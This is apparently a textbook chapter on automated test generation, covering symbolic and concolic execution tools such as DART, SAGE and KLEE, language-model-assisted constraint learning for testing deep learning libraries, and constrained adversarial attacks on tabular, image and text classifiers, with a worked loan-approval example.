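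*CUTE* (Sen, Marinov and Agha) later extended the method to C functions whose inputs contain pointers, such as linked lists. Testing these functions requires generating whole structures in memory as well as numbers. *Cute and jcute* (Sen and Agha, 2006) extended the method to concurrent Java programs.

SAGE, a Microsoft tool described in *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, 2008), tests large applications that read files. It records an application's run on a well-formed file, then negates the recorded branch conditions one at a time and solves for a new file each time. Because it starts from a valid file, it doesn't have to discover the whole format. With no built-in knowledge of any format, SAGE found more than 30 new bugs in Windows applications. The paper reports that it also detected a known security hole in the handling of animated cursors that extensive random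 fuzzing and static analysis had missed. Microsoft later used the method on hundreds of applications. *Billions and Billions of Constraints* (Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar) reports that it found a third of all the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7.

### KLEE

KLEE, which Cadar, Dunbar and Engler presented in 2008, doesn't need a first concrete run. When both sides of a branch are possible, it copies the program's state and follows both. It also treats each dangerous operation as a branch. The loan program divides by t on line 4, so KLEE would use the solver to check whether t could be 0 there. Line 1 rules that out, but if a programmer deleted line 1, KLEE would produce a record with t = 0 as a test case.

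Cadar and colleagues ran KLEE for about an hour on each of the 89 programs in GNU Coreutils, the standard collection of Unix commands such as ls and sort. The resulting tests covered 84.5% of the lines of code, compared with 67.7% for the test suite the developers had built up over fifteen years. KLEE needed only 3,321 tests, not counting those that simulated failing system calls. It found ten bugs in Coreutils, three of which had been there since at least 1992. Across all 452 programs in the study, it found 56 serious bugs.

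In a comparison on 15 of the Coreutils programs, KLEE also covered much more code than random testing. Giving the random tester enough time to run 44% more tests raised its average coverage by only one percentage point and did not change coverage for 11 of the 15 programs.

A test can cover a line without checking that its result is correct. KLEE looks for crashes and similar low-level errors, whereas the developers' tests usually compare the output with the expected one. To make KLEE check for some wrong results too, the tester can write an assertion, a statement that must hold at a certain point in the program. KLEE then uses the solver to find an input that reaches the assertion and makes it false. In the terms of property-based testing, this input meets Pre and breaks Post. If the solver returns unsat, no input on that path can break the assertion.

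Cadar and colleagues used assertions to compare 67 Coreutils programs with the versions in BusyBox, a collection for small devices. They found, among other differences, that a BusyBox command for comparing files treated two different files as identical. An assertion could also state that a model gives the right answer, but the solver would then need the model written as a formula.

### Valid according to the program

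An input that satisfies the path condition to line 5 meets all the loan rules, because lines 1 to 4 put those rules into the formula. If line 4 were missing, the solver could return (7, 10, 0.2). The program would crash on that record, but no applicant has it. A tester who knows that another part of the system computes r can add the missing rule as an assumption, which the tool includes in every path condition. However, a false assumption hides bugs, because it can make the path condition for a real crash unsatisfiable, as would happen here if the tester assumed that nobody has more than two closed accounts.

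Godefroid and colleagues ran into this problem with oSIP, a library for internet telephony. DART found ways to crash 65% of its roughly 600 public functions, with at most 1,000 runs per function. Most of the crashes happened because DART passed a null pointer and the function used it without checking. The documentation did not explain which functions accept null pointers, so Godefroid and colleagues could not tell how many of the crashes mattered. Looking more closely at a smaller group of functions, they found one crash that clearly did matter, in which a message of more than 2.5 megabytes sent from outside could crash the library's parser.

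DART's other large test shows how much its results depend on which messages an attacker is allowed to send. The test used a C implementation of the Needham-Schroeder protocol, which lets two parties verify each other's identity. Researchers already knew of an attack on the protocol. With no restrictions on the attacker's messages, DART made the implementation fail after 664 runs, in about two seconds. However, an unrestricted search can solve for any secret number in the code, while a real attacker would have to guess it.

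Godefroid and colleagues therefore added rules for what the attacker can do, such as decrypting only messages encrypted with its own key. DART then found the complete known attack after 328,459 runs, which took 18 minutes. It then found a failure in a version of the program that was supposed to contain the fix, because the programmer had implemented the fix incompletely.

### Too many paths

In the loan program, five branches give six paths, because each rejection ends the run. If the program logged each broken rule and continued, there could be up to 2^5, or 32, paths. For the 360 relations in the botnet data, a checker that stops at the first violation has 361 paths, while one that continues could have up to 2^360, more than 10^108. Testers call this exponential growth path explosion. In *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation*, Godefroid says that running every path does not scale to large,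 realistic programs, and proposes combining analyses of separate parts of the program.

Loops make the problem worse. Suppose the program computes o by looping through a list of accounts and counting the open ones. A list of ten accounts gives 2^10 = 1,024 paths, even though o can take only eleven values. If the length of the list is symbolic too, every possible length adds its own set of paths.

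With a memory limit of one gigabyte, KLEE's number of unfinished states peaked at an average of 51,385 per Coreutils program. KLEE alternates between two ways of choosing which state to continue. One starts at the beginning of the program and picks a side at random at each fork, so thousands of states produced by a loop are together chosen no more often than a single state on the other side of the fork. The other favours states close to untested code.

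### Formulas the solver cannot handle

Solving the formulas also takes time. Before optimisation, KLEE spent 92% of its running time in the solver. For the same work, two techniques together reduced the average number of solver calls from 13,717 to 699, and the running time from 300 seconds to 20. One leaves out conditions irrelevant to the current question, and the other reuses earlier answers. For instance, if the solver has already shown that some conditions contradict one another, any larger set containing them has no solution either. Some formulas remained too hard, so Cadar and colleagues had to shrink a large buffer in the sort command's code before KLEE could test it.

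Floating-point numbers, the usual way for computers to store fractions, cause errors if the solver uses exact arithmetic. A programmer might write line 4 as "if r · t ≠ o", which is the same rule in exact arithmetic. An applicant with 1 open account out of 49 has r = 1/49. In standard double precision, multiplying the stored ratio by 49 gives 0.9999999999999999, so the program rejects a genuine record that the exact formula accepts. Rerunning each solution on the real program exposes the mismatch but doesn't supply a better input. Some solvers can model the rounding itself, but this usually takes more computation. The original KLEE did not support symbolic floating-point numbers, so it could not have solved for r.

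Programs also call code that the tool cannot analyse, such as the operating system. Cadar and colleagues wrote about 2,500 lines of simplified models for some 40 system calls, so that KLEE could explore different results from each call. DART runs library functions as they are and gets only the result for the current input, so it may miss other behaviour.

Bappah, Noureddine and colleagues (2026) write in *RECON* that path explosion and the need to model functions are still the main obstacles to analysing Android apps. Their tool works backwards from the code of interest, using a large language model to interpret conditions and framework calls. They report that it is 5.8 times faster than angr, an established symbolic execution tool. However, RECON describes the conditions for a human analyst and does not aim for the complete formulas that a solver would need to produce an input.

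### One solution out of many

A solver can return any solution to the constraints, and that solution may be a poor test. For the crash in the loan program, it could well return (0, 3, 0), an applicant with no open accounts. There are 998 solutions with t up to 1,000, but running the solver again won't necessarily produce a different one. Naziri, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* that Z3, a widely used SMT solver, returns the same solution by default when given the same constraints.

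SMT sampling methods draw many varied solutions from one formula. Naziri and colleagues combine two simple techniques, blocking and bucketing. Blocking forbids some of the values that appeared in earlier solutions, much as Target excludes each solution it has already tested. On the loan program, blocking alone might yield (1, 4, 0.25) and then (2, 5, 0.4), because Z3 tends to return values close to the limits in the constraints. Bucketing divides a variable's range into intervals and picks one at random for each call. If the chosen interval for t were 501 to 600, the solver might return 498 open accounts out of 501. Bucketing spreads the solutions out, but the sample may not be uniform because the solver still determines the value within each interval.

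### Learning the rules and then solving them

Naziri and colleagues developed these techniques for Centaur, a tool that tests PyTorch and TensorFlow, two libraries for building neural networks. The functions in these libraries take tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions, and often have complicated rules about which tensors can be combined. PyTorch can add a tensor of shape (5, 3, 4, 1) to one of shape (3, 1, 1), but not one of shape (3, 4) to one of shape (2, 4). When the dimensions are paired starting from the last, the two sizes in each pair must be equal, or one of them must be 1 or missing. The documentation often puts such rules on a separate page or leaves them out.

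One earlier tool, ACETest, extracts the rules from the library's own input checks. Those checks may lie behind a long series of function calls and loops, and the resulting path explosion hinders extraction. ACETest could not extract any rules for PyTorch's absolute-value function.

Centaur instead uses a language model to generate candidate rules. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, receives the documentation, some error messages, example rules, and a grammar for writing rules as logical formulas. It produces about 93 candidates per function in one minute. Centaur discards candidates that break the grammar or contain type errors, then tests the rest against an average of 117 valid inputs per function, some generated by the language model and others made by altering those. It keeps only the rules that all of these inputs satisfy.

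A false rule can pass that test by coincidence. If every loan in a sample happened to have at least one open account, "o ≥ 1" would look like a domain constraint. Centaur therefore leaves out each rule in turn, generates inputs without it, and runs the function on them. If the share of valid inputs does not fall, it drops the rule. Without "o ≥ 1", the generated inputs would include applicants with no open accounts, whom the loan program accepts, so Centaur would drop that rule. The same step removes duplicate rules, but it can also discard a true rule that the generated inputs rarely break.

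Z3 then finds a type, shape and value range for each tensor that satisfy the remaining rules. Centaur fills in the numbers at random, so one solution can produce many test inputs.

To check the rules, Naziri and colleagues wrote out the correct ones by hand for 30 functions. Centaur found 63 of the 67 correct rules, and 158 of the 168 rules it produced were correct. On average, 13.9% of random inputs to these functions were valid. With Centaur's rules, at least 97% were valid for every function. To limit the manual work, they sampled only functions for which Centaur had produced fewer than 15 rules, so its accuracy may be lower on more complicated functions.

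In a wider comparison, about 98% of Centaur's inputs for PyTorch and 99% for TensorFlow were valid. The best results from the three competing tools were 64% for PyTorch and 58% for TensorFlow. An input counted as valid if the function did not raise an error, so the standard is again the library's own checks.

The gain in code coverage was much smaller. With three minutes per function, Centaur covered on average 150 more branches than ACETest and 203 more than TitanFuzz, which has a language model write the test inputs directly. Neither difference was statistically significant. Centaur covered 9,608 more branches than the third tool, Pathfinder, a statistically significant difference, but Pathfinder focuses on a limited part of the library code. With ten minutes per function, TitanFuzz covered more branches than Centaur on TensorFlow. Naziri and colleagues attribute this to hardware-specific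 rules that TitanFuzz's language model had learned and that Centaur's rule set did not include.

Centaur led to 26 bug reports, of which the developers had confirmed 18 and fixed one by the time of publication. Most of the reports concerned different results on a CPU and a GPU, and seven concerned crashes. In one, PyTorch crashed on an input that divided a tensor's channels into more groups than there were channels. The documentation appeared to allow this input, and the code had no check to reject it. Naziri and colleagues did not run the other tools in the bug hunt, so it is unclear how many of these bugs those tools would have found.

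Learned rules can also be classifiers. In *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning*, Molina, Naziri and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict from tensor shapes and the other arguments whether a function would accept an input. Z3 cannot solve these classifiers the way it solves Centaur's rules, so Molina and colleagues used the classifiers to filter the inputs that ACETest had generated. The average share of valid inputs among those that ACETest ran rose from 29.1% to 60.7%. For one TensorFlow function, the filter cut 5,000 generated inputs to 332 and the total time from 32 seconds to 10. The number of valid inputs fell from 235 to 143, but ACETest produced them about twice as fast.

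## Why gradient attacks produce invalid inputs

A neural network's code has few branches for a symbolic execution tool to negate, but its output usually changes smoothly with its input. A tester can therefore calculate which small change to the input would raise the loss fastest. A gradient attack repeatedly calculates and applies such changes until the model gives a wrong answer. It requires only access to the model, not a generator or a solver. On tabular data, however, it often produces impossible records.

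### One step of PGD

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the attack that Sheatsley and colleagues chose in 2021 as the state of the art among attacks that use only first derivatives. It starts from the original input x and repeatedly applies the update

x_(k+1) = clip(x_k + α · sign(∇L(x_k, y)))

x_k is the input after k steps, and L(x_k, y) is the model's loss on it when the correct label is y. The gradient ∇L contains one number per feature, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that feature alone increases. The sign function reduces each of these numbers to +1, −1 or 0, and α is the step size. The clip function moves any feature that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed value. This clipping is a projection, which explains the "projected" in projected gradient descent (PGD). "Gradient descent" comes from the usual way of training a network, which adjusts the weights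 to lower the loss, although PGD adjusts the input to raise it.

In the loan example, the correct answer is rejection, so the loss should grow as s falls. A common choice with this property is log(1 + e^(−s)). At the original record, its gradient is about −2.13 for r, −0.04 for o and +0.04 for t, so PGD lowers r, lowers o and raises t. Suppose each feature's step is as large as its budget. Then one step leads from (8, 10, 0.8) to (7, 11, 0.7), where

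s = 3.5 + 0.7 − 1.1 − 3.5 = −0.4

and the model approves. This is the lowest-scoring record in the budget, but 7/11 is not 0.7, so it is useless as a test of how the model treats real applicants.

With any other nonzero weights, PGD would still have ended at an invalid input. The gradient's signs never change in a linear model, so PGD eventually pushes each feature to one end of its allowed range. That leaves eight possible endpoints, with o at 7 or 9, t at 9 or 11, and r at 0.7 or 0.9. All eight are invalid because r never equals o/t, which is 0.778, 0.636, 1 or 0.818 for the four pairs of counts.

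### How the steps break the rules

Each number in the gradient measures how s responds when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. Real records don't always allow such a change. When the applicant closes one of 8 open accounts, r also falls, from 0.8 to 0.7, and s falls by 0.6 in total. The gradient's entry for o accounts for only 0.1 of that. The entry can even have the wrong sign. If the model subtracted 0.1o instead of adding it, PGD would raise o to lower s. But reopening a closed account would also raise r to 0.9, and s would rise by 0.4.

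Network data has the same structure. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi et al., 2022) gives an example from botnet detection, with features for the number of bytes, the number of connections, and the number of bytes per connection. The first must equal the product of the other two, but PGD changes all three separately.

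Small steps can give fractional values to features that must be whole numbers. With steps of a quarter of the budget, PGD reaches (7.75, 10.25, 0.775) and then (7.5, 10.5, 0.75), where s is −0.05 and the model approves the applicant. An attack that stops at the first success would return an applicant with 7.5 open accounts. Rounding the counts can undo the success. Python rounds halves to the nearest even number, which gives (8, 10, 0.75). The model rejects that record because s is 0.05, and the record is still invalid.

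PGD can also produce invalid categories. Programmers often store a category as several columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. PGD treats these values as continuous and may return a connection that is 0.9 TCP and 0.1 UDP.

The basic attack also uses one step size and one budget for all features, whatever their scales. With a budget of 0.1, an attack on the loan model could lower the ratio to 0.7 but never close an account, and with a budget of 1, it could lower the ratio to −0.2. The separate budgets in the loan example avoid both problems.

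PGD uses only the sign of each gradient and discards its size. In the worked step, the change in r accounts for 0.5 of the 0.7 by which s fell, and the two counts account for 0.1 each, yet PGD moved all three as far as it could. Each additional feature that moves could break another rule. In every record of the botnet experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues, PGD changed every feature it was allowed to change, while FENCE, an attack designed around the domain constraints, left most features unchanged.

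Some domain constraints are also hard to build into the PGD update. A record either satisfies or breaks a rule such as "UDP traffic has no TCP flags". Most small changes to the record don't alter the result of this yes-or-no test, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction to follow. A tester can replace some rules with a measure of how badly a record breaks them, such as the gap between r and o/t. But when a rule requires a whole number, such a measure can impede the attack. As o moves from 8 towards 7, its distance to the nearest whole number grows until o reaches 7.5, so the first small steps increase the violation.

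### How often the outputs are invalid

Sheatsley and colleagues published an early measurement in 2021, using two security datasets. One, NSL-KDD, contains about 148,500 records of network traffic, either benign or from one of four kinds of attack. The other describes 10,000 web pages, half of them phishing. They reduced the traffic data to 11 features and the web page data to 10 to make the rules easier to learn. An algorithm found 5,330 rules for the traffic data and 1,995 for the web pages. Each PGD step moved the continuous features by 0.01, or about 1% of their range.

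When PGD ran for more than ten steps, at least 60% of its outputs broke a rule in both datasets, and the highest rate was 82%. Fractional categories can't have caused these violations, because Sheatsley and colleagues made categories change in whole units.

Rules learned from data can also reject genuine records, so the attack figures need a baseline. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned rules from the training data alone, 1.7% of genuine test records in the traffic data and 0.45% in the phishing data broke at least one rule. The comparison is inexact because they tested PGD's outputs against rules learned from the full datasets. But with their method, extra data only removes rules, so the stricter rules from the training data should have rejected at least as many of PGD's outputs.

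The same experiment included an attack that changes only the most influential feature at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its outputs were invalid, compared with nearly 60% for PGD. This fits the explanation that PGD breaks so many rules partly because it moves so many features.

PGD did even worse in the 2022 experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues, who checked its outputs against explicit formulas for the relations between features. None of the botnet or Windows malware records it produced satisfied them. Attacks that don't use gradients can also produce invalid inputs. On the malware data, a genetic algorithm that ignored the constraints produced valid feature vectors only 2% of the time. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports a related problem with HopSkipJump, an image attack that needs only the model's decisions. Without constraints,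 it produced feature values whose distribution differed substantially from that of the original data. A constrained version preserved the table's logic and took little extra time.

Many attacks on tabular data are adapted from attacks on images. The 2025 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues found 61 attacks in 53 studies. Nineteen of the attacks use gradients, and 13 of those adapt an image attack, usually by adding a correction step or a penalty for violated constraints. Of the studies, 38 enforce types and ranges, but only 28 deal with relations between features. Some of the 28 rely on generative models, which are trained to imitate real data and so may learn its constraints indirectly. But the review cites a study in which up to 99% of the rows generated by such models violated domain constraints.

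Some recent evaluations still leave these relations out. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested models that learn from many tables in advance and then classify new rows using labelled examples supplied at prediction time. They trained a small neural network to imitate each target model, ran 50 steps of PGD on the imitation, and tried the results on the target. The attack kept each feature within the budget and the range seen in the data, but it could change any feature and did not enforce feature types or relations between features.

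In most settings, this attack fooled the target more often than random noise of the same size, so the direction of the change mattered. Nassiri and colleagues call the result a "model-space vulnerability" and do not claim that the altered records could be real traffic. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* provides stronger evidence about realistic attacks, because it enforced domain constraints and still found weaknesses in models of this kind.

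Valid adversarial inputs can be common even when an attack produces many invalid outputs. In the loan example, PGD's full step missed two valid ones. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) built attacks that obeyed rules learned from network data, and these still made models misclassify more than 95% of records. Even when the attacker controlled only five randomly chosen features, about half the attempts succeeded. They concluded that constraints do not appear to make a domain robust. The 2021 paper used a different method to learn and enforce the rules and reached the opposite conclusion, so how much constraints protect a model seems to depend on the rules and the attack.

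### Images and text

The automated validators in Riccio and Tonella's study measure how similar an image is to the classifier's training images, because no formula like r = o/t separates valid images from invalid ones. Each validator contains a network trained to compress and reconstruct those training images. The network is worse at reconstructing images unlike them, so the validator rejects an image if its reconstruction differs too much from the original.

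These validators agreed with human assessors 78% of the time. They rejected some valid images and accepted some invalid ones. The image generator DeepXplore altered the black background of handwritten digits, and the validators accepted only 35% of its images. People accepted 81%, because a digit on a grey background is still easy to read. On photographs, the validators accepted every image from another generator, Sinvad, but people accepted only 60% of the images on which two assessors agreed. The validators had learned so many small details from the large photograph collection that they could reconstruct almost anything, including patchworks that meant nothing to a person.

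A valid image may also have a new correct label. Among the valid images of house numbers, only 38% on average kept their original label, and only 9% of Sinvad's did. If a generator turns a 5 into a 1 and the model answers 1, the model is right, but an automatic test would count this as an error. The figures for individual generators are rough, since Riccio and Tonella used 100 images per generator for each set of digits and 20 for the photographs. All the images in a set also started from the same class, either the digit 5 or pizza.

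Newer validators use several measurements. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines reconstruction error with other image measures. It also applies active learning, in which the program selects which images a person should label next, so that people don't have to inspect every image. Its validator significantly outperformed those that rely on reconstruction error alone or on a single measure of visual information.

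The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes other checks in use, such as semantic similarity, average distance from the original input, and human inspection. Distance is a weak test of validity because a tiny change can make a record impossible.

A gradient step on text can produce a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any sentence, so attacks on text often edit the words or letters directly. The 2022 study by Dyrmishi and colleagues compares two such attacks on film reviews and other short texts. DeepWordBug swaps characters, and might turn "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". TextFooler replaces words with near-synonyms, and might produce "faintly executed comedy".

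Dyrmishi and colleagues call a text attack realistic if it meets four conditions from earlier work, which cover meaning, grammar, overlap with the original, and whether a reader would be suspicious. They checked the successful outputs with a proofreading program, which filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's texts but only 7.31% of TextFooler's.

This shows that character swaps are easy to detect, but a proofreading program is a limited test of validity. People make typing errors, so a misspelled review can be genuine. The synonym attack can also change a review's meaning without introducing spelling errors. For example, "faintly executed" does not clearly mean that a comedy is bad. The attack has the same weakness as the image generators that changed a digit, because a grammatical sentence may no longer match its original label.

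### When invalid inputs are useful

Whether an input is invalid depends partly on where the system gets its data. Suppose a lender's website lets applicants type in the ratio and sends the record straight to the model. A dishonest applicant could then enter (7, 11, 0.7) and get the loan, even though no real credit history matches that record. If the lender instead computes the ratio from the two counts, the applicant cannot submit that record.

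The same record is a good test of input checking. Line 4 of the loan program in the previous section should reject it, and if the program accepts it, the check is missing or faulty. The remedy is to fix the check, which is easier than making the model robust to every impossible combination. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that network operators could also use broken rules to pick out traffic that needs attention, and that a rising rate of violations could show that normal traffic has changed.

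Using invalid inputs for adversarial training is more disputed. In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial inputs and train the model to classify them correctly. Invalid inputs are quick to produce. On the malware data, PGD took 0.002 seconds per example, while AIMED, an attack that edits real program files and checks that they still run, took 45 seconds. If training on PGD's outputs also protected a model against AIMED, developers could skip the slower attack.

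Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this idea on seven datasets in three domains. For each one, they trained models with cheap, unrealistic examples and with realistic ones, then measured accuracy under a realistic attack. These are the results for one botnet dataset, one set of film reviews and the malware data:

| Task | Realistic attack | Accuracy without hardening | After training on unrealistic examples | After training on realistic examples |
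|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | FENCE | 0% | 100% (PGD) | 100% |
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% (DeepWordBug) | 17.7% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% (PGD) | 95.2% |

PGD's examples also gave full protection on the other two botnet datasets. Unrealistic examples helped on text, though always less than realistic ones, and did almost nothing on malware. Extending the text training from 5 to 20 rounds and using four times as many malware examples did not close the gap with realistic examples.

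Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the directions in which the attacks moved each input. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity between PGD and FENCE averaged 0.88 to 0.97, depending on the botnet dataset. Both attacks also made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. On malware, the similarity between PGD and AIMED was only 0.39, and AIMED moved its examples much further. Invalid examples can therefore help if they resemble the realistic attack closely enough, but a developer needs some realistic examples to check the resemblance.

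The malware detector was a random forest, which has no gradient, so PGD attacked a neural network trained as a stand-in. PGD's examples might have been more useful if it could have attacked the detector directly. Satisfying the stated rules also did not guarantee that examples were useful. Training on examples from a genetic algorithm that obeyed all the feature rules for the malware data left accuracy at 75.8%, slightly below that of the untreated model.

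The botnet result also leaves open whether training with PGD increased false alarms. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured robustness only on botnet traffic, where a detector that flags everything would score 100%. For unaltered data, they report ROC AUC, which measures how well the detector's scores rank botnet traffic above normal traffic. The AUC hardly changed after training with PGD, but it doesn't depend on the threshold at which the detector raises an alarm.

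Using invalid inputs to compare models is riskier than using them for training. For example, a second loan model might be identical to the first except that it subtracts 3.15 instead of 3.5. PGD still fools it, because (7, 11, 0.7) scores −0.05, but the lowest score among the seven valid records is 0.05, so it rejects them all. An attack that ignores the rules therefore succeeds against both models, although a real applicant within the budget can fool only the first.

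*TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark of robustness for deep-learning models on tabular data, found that under standard training, a model's robustness to attacks that ignored domain constraints had no relation to its robustness to attacks that obeyed them. A linear relation appeared for only three model architectures, and only with both adversarial training and data augmentation, which adds artificial records to the training set.

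## Putting the constraints inside the attack

An attack that ignores the domain constraints can use all its steps on impossible records. Researchers have therefore built attacks that handle the constraints during the search. Many of these attacks need a measure of how badly a record breaks a rule, not just whether it does, so they start by turning each rule into a number.

### From a rule to a penalty

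In their 2021 paper, Simonetto and colleagues gave a general translation for every formula in their constraint language. Each rule becomes a penalty, a function that equals 0 when a record satisfies the rule and grows with the size of the violation:

- a = b becomes |a − b|
- a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b)
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two penalties
- "A or B" becomes the smaller of the two penalties

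For a strict inequality, a < b, the translation adds a tiny constant to a − b, so that equal values count as a violation. If a feature's value must come from a fixed list, the penalty is the distance to the nearest value on the list. A record's total penalty is the sum of the penalties for all the rules.

The invalid record that PGD reached in the loan example, (7, 11, 0.7), satisfies t ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ o ≤ t, so those rules add nothing to the penalty. The ratio rule, r = o/t, adds |0.7 − 7/11|, or about 0.064. The size of a penalty depends on how the tester writes the rule. For any t ≥ 1, r · t = o is the same rule as r = o/t, but its penalty for this record is |7.7 − 7| = 0.7, eleven times as large. The difference matters when an attack weighs the penalty against something else, but not in a yes-or-no check.

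### Subtracting the penalty from the loss

C-PGD, one of two attacks in the 2021 paper, keeps PGD's steps, but instead of the loss alone it maximises

loss(x′, y) − penalty(x′)

so a step that breaks a rule has to gain more in loss than it costs in penalty.

The loan example shows how delicate that balance can be. With the loss from the previous section, log(1 + e^(−s)), the invalid record (7, 11, 0.7) has a loss of 0.913 and a penalty of 0.064, so its score is 0.849 after subtracting the penalty. The valid adversarial record (7, 10, 0.7) has a loss of 0.854 and no penalty, so it scores 0.005 higher. If the tester halved the penalty's weight, the invalid record would score higher, at 0.881. If the weight is very large, the attack may hardly move away from the original record, which also has no penalty. A penalty therefore trades validity against misclassification without guaranteeing either.

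The record with the highest total can still be impossible. If the attack treats the counts as continuous and the penalty covers only the ratio rule, the maximum total is 0.872, at (7.7, 11, 0.7). This record satisfies the ratio rule exactly, but it is invalid because the number of open accounts must be a whole number.

C-PGD includes only convex penalties in the loss and leaves the other rules to a separate repair function. A convex penalty is bowl-shaped, so every local minimum is also a global one. The loss can include the rule "total debt equals mortgage debt plus card debt" because its penalty is convex, but C-PGD would repair r = o/t, whose penalty is not.

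Simonetto and colleagues attacked a neural network on 4,000 Lending Club applications. Plain PGD changed the decision for 22.2% of them but never produced a valid record. C-PGD produced valid records for 61.7% and changed the decision for 22.0%, but its feasible success rate, the share of applications for which it found an input that was both valid and misclassified, was only 9.85%. If validity and misclassification had been independent, that rate would have been about 13.6%, so achieving one seems to have made the other harder.

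On the botnet data, plain PGD fooled the model on every record, while C-PGD fooled it on only 17.6%. Neither produced any valid records. Simonetto and colleagues attribute C-PGD's poor result to the 360 relations, each of which adds a penalty term to the objective. The gradients of these terms point in different, sometimes opposing, directions.

### Repairing the record after each step

A repair changes the record so that it satisfies the rule. If an equation defines one feature in terms of others, the attack can recompute that feature. For (7, 11, 0.7), this gives r = 7/11 ≈ 0.636. The new record is valid, and the model still approves it because s is about −0.72. However, r is 0.164 below its original value, which exceeds the budget of 0.1.

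Clipping r back to the budget would return it to 0.7 and make the record invalid again. The order of the two operations matters because the second can undo the first. C-PGD's published formula repairs and then clips, so its output is within the budget but may break a rule. CAPGD, which Simonetto and colleagues introduced in 2024 as the successor to C-PGD, clips and then repairs. A tester who uses that order has to check the distance again at the end.

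CAPGD also adjusts its step size according to its progress, whereas C-PGD shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule. CAPGD starts with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective, or if the best value has stalled at the current step size. Each step also carries over part of the previous one, which keeps the attack from changing direction too abruptly. CAPGD runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget, in case the first run gets stuck among invalid records.

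In the loan example, the attack's success depends on both the step size and the starting point. From the original record, a full-size step followed by a repair ends outside the budget, as shown above. A half-size step leads to (7.5, 10.5, 0.75), which rounds to 8 open accounts out of 10. Recomputing the ratio gives 0.8, which returns the attack to the original record. If the attack instead starts from the random point (9, 11, 0.8), a full-size step lowers o to 8, while t stays at 11 because the budget allows no more. The repair then sets r to 0.727, giving (8, 11, 0.727), one of the two valid adversarial records.

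The 2024 experiments covered four datasets and five neural-network architectures for tabular data. CAPGD succeeded on 6,597 records on which both C-PGD and LowProFool, another gradient attack, failed. It also succeeded on all 132 records where C-PGD did and all 3 where LowProFool did. On the botnet data, however, CAPGD left the accuracy of all five models unchanged.

### Searching with separate goals

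MoEvA2, the other attack in the 2021 paper, is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate records and improves it over many generations. It tries to lower three quantities without adding them together: the model's score for the correct class, the distance from the original, and the total penalty. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. The records (7, 11, 0.7) and (7, 10, 0.7) don't dominate each other, because the first has a lower score for the correct class, while the second has no penalty and is closer to the original. Both can therefore stay in the population, and the attack doesn't need weights to choose between them.

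The search starts with copies of the original record, which is valid. In each generation, MoEvA2 combines pairs of records, randomly alters features that the attacker can change, and favors candidates that no other candidate dominates. Combining two invalid records can produce a valid one. For example, (7, 10, 0.8) and (8, 10, 0.7) both break the ratio rule, but taking the counts from the first and the ratio from the second gives (7, 10, 0.7), which satisfies it.

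Simonetto and colleagues measured a feasible success rate of 97.5% for MoEvA2 on the Lending Club network and 100% on the botnet network, compared with 9.85% and 0% for C-PGD. MoEvA2 uses the model's score but not its gradient, so it also works on random forests, where its success rate ranged from 5.4% to 41.5% across four datasets.

The drawback is that evaluating so many candidates takes time. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues combined the two approaches in the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which runs CAPGD first and uses MoEvA2 only on the records where CAPGD fails. Combining the attacks makes sense because each succeeds on some records where the other fails. In a comparison that also included a third attack, BF*, only CAPGD succeeded on 477 records and only MoEvA2 succeeded on 953.

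The table gives some of the results. Its accuracy figures cover only records from the class an attacker would want to escape, such as rejected loans or botnet traffic. An invalid output counts as a failed attack.

| Data and model | Accuracy before attack | After CAPGD | After MoEvA2 | After CAA | MoEvA2 time | CAA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 50 s | 10 s |
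| Loans, VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 49 s | 13 s |
| Loans, STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% | 60 s | 57 s |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 157 s | 182 s |
| Botnet, RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 98 s | 112 s |

CAA had the best result, or tied for it, in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was STG on the loan data, where BF* lowered accuracy to 53.0%. CAA saves the most time when CAPGD succeeds on most of the records. On the botnet data, CAPGD never succeeds, so CAA takes slightly longer than MoEvA2 alone.

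The apparent robustness in the last row depends on how long the search runs. MoEvA2 had 100 iterations in these experiments. With 200, the accuracy of RLN and VIME on the botnet data fell below 40%, and with 1,000 it fell to zero. Extra iterations of CAPGD had no effect. Two other architectures, TabTransformer and STG, remained robust even against the longest search.

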